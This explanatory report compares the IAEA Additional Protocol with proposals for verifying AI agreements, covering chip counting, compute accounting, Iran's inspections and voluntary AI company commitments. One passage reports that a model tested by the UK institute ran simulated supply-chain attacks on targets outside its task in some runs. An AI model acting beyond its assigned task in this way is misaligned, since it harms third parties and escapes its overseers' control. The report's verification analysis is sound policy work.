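# What the spread of the IAEA Additional Protocol suggests for international inspection of AI

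## What the Additional Protocol allows, and what AI inspectors would look at

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. Most of its authority comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. This agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country, but routine inspections centre on the sites that the state has declared. The Additional Protocol is a second, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so that they can look for undeclared activity that the state should have reported. The IAEA's Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that supervises the agency, approved a model text in May 1997. *Safeguards Agreements with the International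 Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), in the NPT Briefing Book, lists 138 states with a protocol in force by the end of 2025, not counting India and the five nuclear-weapon states.

AI has no comparable inspectorate. Some researchers want one, or at least want governments to be able to check each other's promises about AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. The Additional Protocol is a useful precedent because it was written to repair an inspection system that had publicly failed, and much of its 1997 text addresses specific things inspectors had missed.

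### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. It declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory at its Al Tuwaitha research centre, and IAEA inspectors worked there for years without detecting a weapons programme. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much wider powers in the country. The IAEA reported to its General Conference that the first inspection under those powers ran from 14 to 22 May 1991, mostly in and around Tuwaitha, with one short-notice visit to a site called Tarmiya.

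*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history prepared at American national laboratories, lists what this team and its successors uncovered. Elsewhere on the Tuwaitha site, in buildings that Iraq had never declared and inspectors had never entered, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and converted uranium into the chemical forms needed for enrichment. They had also built and run equipment that used large magnets to enrich uranium (raise its share of the isotope that fissions readily). At other sites, the programme had a conversion plant, two plants for magnetic enrichment, a centrifuge plant and a plant for developing the weapon itself, though some of these were not yet running. According to the IAEA's record of its 1991 conference, Australia's delegate singled out the undeclared plutonium work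 because part of it had taken place inside safeguarded facilities.

The rules explain more of this than carelessness does. Inspectors could routinely visit only "strategic points", places inside declared facilities that the IAEA and the state had agreed on beforehand. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of its own uranium concentrate, which was at too early a stage of processing for the reporting rules to apply. Foreign firms sold Iraq centrifuge parts and specialised power supplies, and no rule obliged the exporting governments to tell the IAEA. A state also did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material went in, so Iraq could nearly finish a large plant without breaking its agreement. The IAEA tightened that last rule in 1992, without waiting for a new treaty.

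The failure made one distinction central to nuclear inspection. A declaration is correct if everything on it is there in the stated amounts, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can establish correctness by checking the items on the list, but to establish completeness they need evidence about places that are not on it. The basic agreement already covered both in law, since the states that drafted it in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state reported. In practice, the agency spent nearly all its effort on correctness and had few tools for anything else.

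The IAEA did have a way to ask for access beyond the agreed points, the special inspection, but governments came to see it as an accusation. Rosenthal and colleagues note that at least one state already suspected Tarmiya before the war, but they doubt that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip, because a special inspection would have needed much stronger evidence. The agency did have strong evidence against North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. Dust that inspectors wiped from the equipment indicated several campaigns, and American satellite images showed two structures that looked like disguised waste stores. The IAEA had no routine, non-confrontational way to pursue this evidence, so it formally requested a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the Board reported the matter to the Security Council, which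 could not compel it to comply either.

### Step by step through the 1997 text

A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model protocol between July 1996 and April 1997, and the agency published it as Information Circular 540 (INFCIRC/540). States that sign it in addition to a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept all of its measures. The full text in the NPT Briefing Book has eighteen articles, and the main ones cover declarations, visits, sampling and the protection of secrets.

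Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, the state must give the agency a description of every building on each nuclear site, with a map. It must also report its uranium mines and concentration plants, larger stocks of unprocessed uranium and thorium, and the location of certain wastes. It lists research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds or controls, even if the research involves no nuclear material, and describes its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The state also reports on firms that do the kinds of manufacturing listed in one annex, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. Every quarter, it reports exports of the nuclear equipment listed in a second annex, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. The state updates most of the other information by 15 May each year. Nearly every item corresponds to a gap in the Iraqi case.

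The visits, called complementary access, let inspectors check this fuller picture. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already on a site for a routine visit, they can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, that clause would have given inspectors access to the building next door.

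How far the right reaches depends on the place:

- On a nuclear site, at a mine or at a declared store of nuclear material, inspectors can go in selectively to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there. They need no prior suspicion.
- At other places the state has declared, such as a component factory or a research laboratory, they go in to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the declaration. A state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.
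- Anywhere else in the country, the agency can name a location and ask to take environmental samples there, again to resolve a question. If the samples leave the question open, inspectors may then look around and use radiation detectors.

Environmental sampling means collecting air, water, soil or smears from surfaces. Indoors, smears are usually the most useful. Laboratories can analyse a smear particle by particle and find traces of enrichment or reprocessing that ended long before. The IAEA first used the technique in Iraq. The protocol also provides for sampling over a wide area, but the agency cannot request this until its Board of Governors has approved the method and its procedures.

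Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that keep inspectors from learning commercially sensitive information or information useful to bomb-makers, or that meet safety and security rules. The state can say in its declaration where it expects to want these arrangements. They must not stop the IAEA from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is present. Article 7 does not list permitted techniques, so the agency and the state work them out for each place.

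The Protocol does not let the agency search at will. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Before requesting a visit, it must ordinarily let the state explain an inconsistency, and visits take place in working hours with the state's officials present. A state can reject an individual inspector. The list of permitted activities does not include a right to interview staff, and when the IAEA wanted access to individuals and procurement papers in Iran in 2005, it had to describe this as transparency beyond what the safeguards agreement and the Protocol required. Inspectors cannot force their way in. If a state refuses access, the matter goes back to the Board and perhaps to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea.

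Some of these limits were concessions made to win states' agreement. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment, and that inspectors verify both. States agreed to report only exports, with no systematic checking, and kept dual-use goods (items with civil and nuclear uses) off the lists. Rosenthal and colleagues also credit the agreement to the nuclear-weapon states' willingness to accept at least some of the measures, without which the other states would not have agreed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* summarises how much narrower the nuclear-weapon states' versions are.

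### What there would be to inspect in AI

Inspectors count uranium and plutonium because they are hard to produce and a state cannot build a bomb without one of them. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, and in particular the specialised chips that supply it. A training run, the computation that produces a model, may occupy thousands of these chips for months.

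*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, divides AI inspection into two problems that closely follow the nuclear ones. The first is to confirm, for declared uses of large-scale compute, that the declared computation produced the model and that the model has the properties its developer claims. The second is to detect undeclared uses. Verifiers must account for all the work done in known data centres, where an idle-looking hall is the equivalent of the unvisited buildings at Tuwaitha. They must also establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

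**Chips and where they are.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech method that a willing state could accept immediately. Inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay. In a more technical method, each chip would prove its rough location, for instance by how quickly it answers servers around the world. This would spare the state a visit and reveal little besides the chips' location, but it requires better security inside the chip than exists today. With either method, an agreement would need a list of the chips it covers. The Protocol has a sensible procedure for updating its own equipment lists. The Board can amend them on expert advice, and the changes take effect four months later without new ratification.

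**The size of training runs.** Counting chips shows only what a data centre could do, so both papers rely on compute accounting to establish what it did. The operator keeps a register of jobs, verifiers confirm a good part of it, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Similarly, nuclear accountants working under the basic agreement subtract the material they physically measure from the material on the books and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

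Suppose, as an invented example, that a data centre has 20,000 chips, which gives it 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. Verifiers confirm jobs worth 40 million, and the agreement forbids any run that needs more than 10 million. The remaining 3.2 million are too few for a forbidden run. If the data centre were five times larger and the same share were unconfirmed, 16 million chip-hours would remain, and the operator could no longer prove compliance, even if the chips had been switched off for those hours. Verifiers therefore need more precision at larger facilities, and Scher and Thiergart concede that the argument from leftover hours is not trivial for most of the available methods.

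Verifiers could confirm a job by re-running part of it in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also measure physical signals such as power consumption, or use network taps, which record the data passing between chips.

**The type of work.** Some agreements might restrict training but not inference, the everyday use of a finished model. For these, Scher and Thiergart favour a physical limit, such as a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow link can carry the text that a model writes for its users, but not the much heavier traffic that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Inspectors would verify the wiring without needing to see the code.

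**The model itself.** A rule might require a model to pass a test before release, such as a test of whether it helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Verifiers would then need to know that the model they test is the one the developer deploys. Even then, Baker and colleagues warn, a verified number may not answer the policy question. Verifiers can prove that a training run stayed under a given size, or that a model scored below a given mark, and still not know whether the model is safe. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the material they count is itself an ingredient of the weapon.

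**Undeclared clusters.** Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Monitoring would begin at the factory, or with a one-off count of chips, and continue from there. The Protocol's quarterly export reports rest on the same lesson from Iraq, that one state's sales can be evidence about another state's programme. National intelligence, satellite images and people inside the programme would supply the rest of the evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower schemes and staff interviews as two of their six separate layers of verification, and neither has an equivalent among the Protocol's rights.

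### What is ready in late 2026

Inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips, mount cameras and interview staff. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and use their intelligence services, as they do for other agreements. Baker and colleagues expect these personnel-based methods to need the least preparation, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The chip-level and network methods are less advanced. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get round these methods until researchers make substantial progress on many engineering problems.

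That was the position in 2025. The evidence from 2026 points to more activity but no finished system. The first workshop on verifying AI treaties drew about 40 people, by Cankaya's count in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. In May 2026 the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which the research organisation FAR.AI hosted with the Center for AI Safety, brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss re-running computations, sensors, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs. In August, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described the builders of this technology as a small group of engineers. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a serious effort could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years.

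Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which lets agreed code run on data that neither party can inspect. Verifiers could use it today for computations of low sensitivity, but it is not yet secure enough to protect a frontier model that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal.

Managed access is harder for AI than for nuclear sites. A nuclear inspector can confirm that a room contains no enriched uranium without learning how the factory makes its product. In AI, the code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are both the evidence and the trade secret. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to check this material without revealing it to the verifier. Network taps would commit the operator to a record of what the chips exchanged, which the operator would keep. The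 verifier would later pick random pieces of the record, and the operator would feed them into a sealed computer that releases only an answer in a format both sides fixed in advance. In the discussion of the proposal, one participant suggests starting with inference and relying on later audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

The table sets the main elements of the Protocol beside these proposals. No treaty yet grants any of the rights in the middle column.

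| Element of the Additional Protocol | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites, research and ten-year plans | Declared list of data centres, chip counts and large training runs | Usable now |
| Quarterly reports on equipment exports | Records that follow AI chips from the factory | Methods known; system still to build |
| Complementary access at 24 or 2 hours' notice | Short-notice visits to count chips | Usable now, if the state admits inspectors |
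| Seals and other signs of tampering | Cameras; tamper-proof server enclosures | Cameras usable now; enclosures in development |
| Environmental sampling at a named place | None | Taps and logs, in development, would have to record work as it happens |
| Wide-area environmental sampling | None | Satellite images and intelligence give partial help now |
| Managed access | Secure computing that releases only an agreed answer | Low-sensitivity work only |

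The two empty rows matter most. In North Korea, a smear from a glove box contradicted the official account of work that was already over. Computation leaves no such residue for inspectors to collect, and a person standing beside a rack of chips learns almost nothing about what they are computing now. Inspectors can find out what the chips computed last year only if somebody installed the taps or kept the logs at the time.

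This also explains why Scher and Thiergart write in the same summary that most verification methods need years of research and that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon. Physical access can replace missing technology, so inspectors who cannot read a chip's history can watch the building instead. States would have to accept much more physical access than the Protocol requires. Protocol visits are occasional and need a stated reason, whereas cameras in every large data centre would be permanent, which is much closer to the routine inspection of declared nuclear plants under the basic agreement.

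## Voluntary adoption: how the Protocol spread and where it slowed

The IAEA could not order states to accept the new inspections, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement is a contract between one state and the agency, and neither side can add to it alone. The negotiators therefore put the wider access in a separate protocol that each state could accept or decline. Amending the NPT would not have removed the need for consent, since an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. Governments still dispute whether the treaty in effect obliges its members to accept the Protocol.

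### Volunteers before the Protocol

Before the Additional Protocol existed, some states already gave the IAEA more information than their agreements required. In 1993 the agency's Board endorsed the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report nuclear trade they are not legally required to disclose. The scheme still runs alongside the Protocol. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026), a state might report shipments of uranium concentrate, cargo routes, and transactions too small for the ordinary rules to cover. A state can also report monthly or quarterly what it would otherwise report once a year, so inspectors can follow up sooner.

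In the same years the IAEA tested environmental sampling and wider access at sites in countries that had volunteered to host the trials. Such trials show whether a method works and what it costs, but they provide little evidence of whether it would catch a cheat, because a government with a secret plant is unlikely to volunteer. The reporting scheme has the same bias, except that an honest exporter's report is evidence about the country that received the goods.

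On 23 September 1997, four months after approving the model text, the Board approved protocols for Armenia, Australia, Georgia, the Philippines and Uruguay. Australia signed the same day, and on 12 December its protocol became the first to take effect. Georgia brought its protocol into force in 2003, Armenia and Uruguay in 2004, and the Philippines in 2010.

### The adoption curve

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) gives the date each protocol took effect, up to the end of 2024. Counting those dates by year produces the curve below. The totals include the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The 2025 entry, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, comes from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

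| Year | New | In force | Year | New | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1 | 1 | 2012 | 5 | 117 |
| 1998 | 4 | 5 | 2013 | 3 | 120 |
| 1999 | 3 | 8 | 2014 | 2 | 122 |
| 2000 | 3 | 11 | 2015 | 3 | 125 |
| 2001 | 5 | 16 | 2016 | 2 | 127 |
| 2002 | 3 | 19 | 2017 | 4 | 131 |
| 2003 | 9 | 28 | 2018 | 2 | 133 |
| 2004 | 23 | 51 | 2019 | 2 | 135 |
| 2005 | 8 | 59 | 2020 | 1 | 136 |
| 2006 | 8 | 67 | 2021 | 2 | 138 |
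| 2007 | 11 | 78 | 2022 | 2 | 140 |
| 2008 | 5 | 83 | 2023 | 2 | 142 |
| 2009 | 8 | 91 | 2024 | 1 | 143 |
| 2010 | 11 | 102 | 2025 | 1 | 144 |
| 2011 | 10 | 112 | | | |

For thirteen countries that joined the European Union in 2004 or later, the table gives the date they acceded to the EU's joint protocol, although some had already signed protocols of their own. It lists the United Kingdom under 2020, when the country replaced the protocol it had held as an EU member. Adoption therefore rose somewhat earlier than the table suggests, and the plateau is, if anything, flatter.

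Adoption was slow for six years and then fast for eight. Most of the jump in 2004 came on 30 April, when the Protocol took effect for fourteen western European countries that had signed together in September 1998. Between 2004 and 2011 the number of states with the Protocol in force grew by 84, or more than ten a year. It has not grown by more than five in any year since, and from 2018 onwards it has grown by one or two a year.

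States with large civil nuclear industries and little to hide, such as Japan and Canada, were among the early adopters. This is roughly what one would expect of a voluntary agreement, and it limits what we can learn about deterrence from the early totals. A few states that had pursued nuclear weapons also joined, but their governments had changed course first and used the Protocol to prove it. South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, signed in 2002 and brought the Protocol into force the same day. Libya signed in March 2004, three months after giving up a secret weapons programme, and Iraq's protocol took effect in 2012.

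Bringing a protocol into force has often been harder than signing it. At the end of 2024, twelve states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force, among them Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which all signed in 2005. Thailand took twelve years to bring its protocol into force after signing, and the United States took more than ten. Until a protocol is in force, inspectors gain nothing from it unless the state chooses to apply it early.

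### The 2025 figures, and how long the rest would take

At the end of 2025, the IAEA was applying comprehensive safeguards agreements in 182 states. Of these, 138 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and for 75 of those the agency had drawn its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad reported the same three numbers from the IAEA's annual statement in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), read to the Board in June, also gives 75 and lists the other 63 states as still under evaluation.

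The year before, the IAEA counted 182 agreements, 137 protocols and 75 broader conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International reported 181, 136 and 74 for 2023.

Excluding the five nuclear-weapon states and India, the list shows 130 states with protocols at the end of 2020. Eight more joined over the next five years, or 1.6 a year. Forty-four states with a comprehensive agreement still had no protocol. At that rate, the last of them would join in about 2053.

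Even that is optimistic, because several recent adopters had no comprehensive agreement before. Timor-Leste brought both instruments into force on the same day in 2024, and Guinea and Somalia each brought both into force in 2026. When a state does this, the number of comprehensive agreements and the number of Protocols each rise by one, so the gap between them stays the same. The gap was 45 at the end of both 2023 and 2024, and 44 at the end of 2025. At that pace, a projected date for full coverage means very little, and the actual date depends on what particular governments decide.

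The IAEA campaigns for wider adoption. In the year to June 2025 its staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands. This is probably a sensible use of a small budget, since a government with few lawyers and no reactors may want help more than persuasion. But the campaign is aimed at states with no particular reason to refuse the Protocol, and it does nothing to change the minds of states that have one.

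### What a state gets for joining

The main reward for adopting the Protocol is a broader conclusion from the IAEA. For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency will normally say at most that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To say this of all nuclear material in the country, it must also have used the Protocol's powers to look for undeclared activity and found no sign of any.

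The IAEA can then move to lighter routine inspection, known as integrated safeguards. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but a government needs a reprocessing plant to separate it before using it in a bomb. If inspectors are satisfied that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, they can check the spent fuel less often.

The IAEA now plans inspections separately for each state. Its analysts list the routes by which a country could obtain enough material for a weapon and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five, or longer. Inspectors spend most effort on short routes and on the most sensitive material. By June 2025 the agency had applied a revised version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. For almost all of them, the expected number of visits a year stayed the same or fell compared with the earlier version. That comparison does not measure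 how much lighter inspection is for a state with the Protocol than for one without.

The reward comes late and can lapse, which weakens it as an incentive. Lesotho's protocol took effect in 2010 and Morocco's in 2011, and each country waited thirteen years for its first broader conclusion. The IAEA also decides again each year whether to draw the conclusion. In 2025 it could not do so for Ukraine because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU delegation attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control.

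Many states also have very little inspection to lighten. In mid-2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. (Despite its name, it is unrelated to the Additional Protocol.) Most of the states that the IAEA inspects could therefore expect almost no reduction in inspection.

Reputation probably matters more to some governments than to others. The United Arab Emirates has emphasized its record, and *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reported the country's fourth annual broader conclusion as the agency's highest assurance. That conclusion is useful to a country that wants foreign partners for its reactors, but less useful to one that expects suspicion whatever it does.

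### Iran, which accepted the Protocol twice

In 2002, an opposition group exposed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed the Protocol in December 2003 and agreed to act as though it were already in force, but has never ratified it. Inspectors had the Protocol's wider access for a little over two years. In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol within days.

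Iran accepted the Protocol again as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. It began applying the Protocol provisionally, as the Protocol allows before ratification, on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering an end to inspectors' extra access under the Protocol unless the sanctions were lifted, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol on 23 February 2021.

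Each time, Iran treated the extra access as part of a bargain and withdrew it when the bargain failed. Iran had never ratified the Protocol, so withdrawing access carried no penalty under it. A state that has ratified cannot leave as easily, because the model text has no withdrawal clause. Voluntary access also ended just when other governments had most reason to want it. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium well beyond the limits in the deal, and inspectors could no longer monitor activities such as the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which the basic agreement barely covers.

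What happened next is harder to blame on the Protocol being voluntary. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its basic safeguards agreement, which is binding, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several sites. A 2026 Board resolution recalls that finding. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the IAEA replied that the basic agreement remained in force.

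In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that by November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. The Board passed a resolution critical of Iran that month. Iran's mission in Vienna blames the resolution, and the European governments behind it, for the end of the Cairo arrangement. The mission also says, in Tabnak's *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران* (2026), that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

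In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. In February the agency stopped all field verification in Iran. According to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026), Grossi told the General Conference in September that the agency had had to withdraw its inspectors and had carried out only one inspection in more than six months, at the Bushehr power plant in June. Inspectors were at Bushehr again from 12 to 15 September.

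As of 18 November 2026, IAEA inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) cites a confidential agency report in which Iran says inspections cannot resume until the American military threat ends. The article puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, at 972 pounds (about 440 kilograms). Nobody outside Iran can currently confirm where all of it is.

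If Iran had ratified the Protocol, its decisions to stop applying it in 2006 and 2021 would have broken international law and might have had more serious consequences. Ratification would probably not have kept inspectors at the bombed sites in 2025, since Iran's safeguards agreement was already binding and did not keep them there.

### What AI companies have volunteered

AI has no equivalent of the Protocol for states to sign, only practices that companies have adopted voluntarily. Krawec's study is the most systematic attempt to compare these with nuclear practice. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a state's nuclear programme, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and assessed it on technical, institutional, political and time grounds. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

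She rates a public database of open-source information about AI "high" for feasibility, because independent researchers could build one without permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries. She rates mandatory lists of the hardware in each data centre "low", because they need an authority that can demand them. She rates voluntary reporting "medium". Companies already do some of it, and she thinks they might report more to prevent legislation, for example by publishing incident reports, summaries of the compute they use, or the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

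These are one researcher's judgements of how easily somebody could start, not of how much an outsider would learn. The two seem to conflict here, because the tool Krawec rates lowest would also tell a verifier the most about compute. She partly acknowledges another difference, which is who checks the reports. A state that uses the Voluntary Reporting Scheme sends its data to an agency that can compare it with inspections and other countries' reports, whereas an AI company publishes its report to everyone and nobody has the job of checking it.

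**System cards** are the documents that companies publish with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. They first appeared in 2019, by Krawec's account, and the leading companies now publish them regularly. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but they have to trust the company about the size of the training run, the tests on unreleased versions and the results left out of the document. A company that wants to withdraw can publish a shorter card, and readers may not notice.

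The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under agreements with the companies, sometimes before release. In September 2026 the UK institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release and with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that, in simulation, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Outsiders could not have found this by using the public version. But the company decides what the institute gets to test, and it can end the testing.

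Other countries are joining in on similar terms. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) describes an agreement in which Anthropic commits to joint safety evaluations with Australia's new AI Safety Institute, an advisory body with no AI-specific regulation behind it. The article also proposes a pilot similar to the IAEA's field trials of the 1990s. Australia has about 160 data centres, and the government could support operators who volunteer to install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. The pilot could try measuring electricity use, which early results suggest can help distinguish training from other work. Australia has no frontier AI company of its own, which makes it a plausible host but also means that a successful pilot there would put no frontier developer under inspection.

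**Embedded evaluators.** On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Of the voluntary measures so far, this comes closest to inspection, because evaluators inside a company could in principle see training runs and internal models that never reach the public. How much they could check and publish would depend on the company's terms. A company could end the arrangement, but the evaluators would know at once and, if free to speak, could tell the public. The IAEA could likewise at least report the date on which its access in Iran stopped.

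**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it has no legal force, so a company that pulled out would face no legal penalty, though it might anger the president. Outsiders could check whether a company had appointed an auditor, but they would learn what the auditor found only if somebody published it. Trump planned to name someone to oversee the accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026).

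A company that admits evaluators today is in roughly the same legal position as Iran between 2016 and 2021. It is applying an arrangement that it has not made binding, and it can stop whenever it chooses. The companies may well be far more sincere than Iran was, but an arrangement that depends on the inspected party's willingness will be weakest in a dispute, such as when an evaluator wants to delay a valuable release.

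The IAEA's reward also seems hard to copy for AI at present. Integrated safeguards appeal to a country like Japan because the basic agreement already puts inspectors in its plants, and the Protocol reduces their number. AI companies have no comparable routine inspections to reduce. A government could instead offer volunteers relief from rules it was about to pass, which is close to the motive Krawec suggests, but the offer would appeal to companies only as far as they expected the rules to pass.

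### Decades and months

The IAEA took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to reach an agreed text. The Protocol did not reach half of the 182 states that now have comprehensive agreements until 2010. These delays were tolerable partly because building a bomb from scratch is slow. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react.

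In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, AI policy researcher Brundage doubts that AI would allow so much time. He likes the idea of an international AI inspectorate and thinks the chip supply chain would be easier to watch than the nuclear one. But he considers it plausible that some dangerous change, such as switching off a safety feature in a system that does AI research, could take hours, minutes or even seconds. He also says that the most dangerous activities might take months, and that nobody knows yet.

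The technology under inspection is also changing quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using a stricter version of the measure. Even if the length doubles only every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, while the IAEA now adds one or two protocols a year. An agreement that defined a dangerous training run by its size could be out of date before the second wave of states had ratified it.

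Companies can move much faster than parliaments. In the autumn of 2026, only seventeen days passed between Amodei's essay and the White House Accord. Some states brought the Protocol into force on the day they signed it, but the fourteen western European countries that signed together in 1998 needed more than five years. The accord was quick largely because no legislature had to approve it and no company gave up the right to leave.

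## Legal mandates: treaties, review conferences and domestic law

A company can leave the White House Accord at any time, and Iran could stop applying the Protocol, which it had never ratified, because neither had taken on a legal duty. Supporters of the Protocol have spent more than twenty years trying to establish such a duty for every NPT member. They have argued that the NPT already contains it, asked the UN Security Council for help, and written the Protocol into newer treaties. These efforts have led very few states to accept the Protocol.

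### What the NPT already requires

Article III of the NPT obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection in accordance with the IAEA's "safeguards system", which it does not define. The Additional Protocol has arguably been part of that duty since 1997 if the phrase means whatever system the IAEA currently operates, but it is optional if a state owes only what it negotiated with the agency. The wording gives some support to the narrower reading, because Article III refers to an agreement that the state negotiates and concludes. Practice supports that reading more strongly, since 44 states with comprehensive agreements have no protocol and the IAEA's Board has never found any of them in breach of the NPT for lacking one.

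Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(4) Cooperation with the IAEA* (2023) lists nineteen governments, including Japan, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, that consider the Protocol "an integral part" of the IAEA's system. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, insists that "such voluntary undertakings shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates belong to both groups. South Africa has a protocol and wants every state to have one, but still calls it voluntary.

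The NPT's members could settle the question themselves. Under the general law of treaties, a later agreement among all the parties counts in interpreting a disputed clause. The members meet for a review conference roughly every five years, but by custom these conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so one delegation can block a document.

The 2010 review conference was the last to agree on a final document. The document records that "numerous States" see the Protocol's measures as an integral part of the IAEA's safeguards system. It says that concluding a protocol is "the sovereign decision of any State", but adds that "once in force, the additional protocol is a legal obligation". The conference also encouraged states without a protocol to conclude one as soon as possible and to apply it provisionally until it entered into force. Both supporters and objectors could accept this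 text because it encouraged adoption while confirming that no state could be compelled to adopt a protocol. The clause about a legal obligation adds little, because any agreement binds a state that has brought it into force.

The 2022 conference ended without a document after Russia objected to passages on Ukraine. Its draft, as Hiroshima for Global Peace quotes it, repeated the 2010 wording almost exactly, including the "sovereign decision" and the encouragement to join. In September 2022 the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member states, adopted slightly stronger language. Where a state has both agreements in force, the resolution calls them "the enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" are a compromise that makes the Protocol the standard only for states that have already accepted it.

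### New York, May 2026

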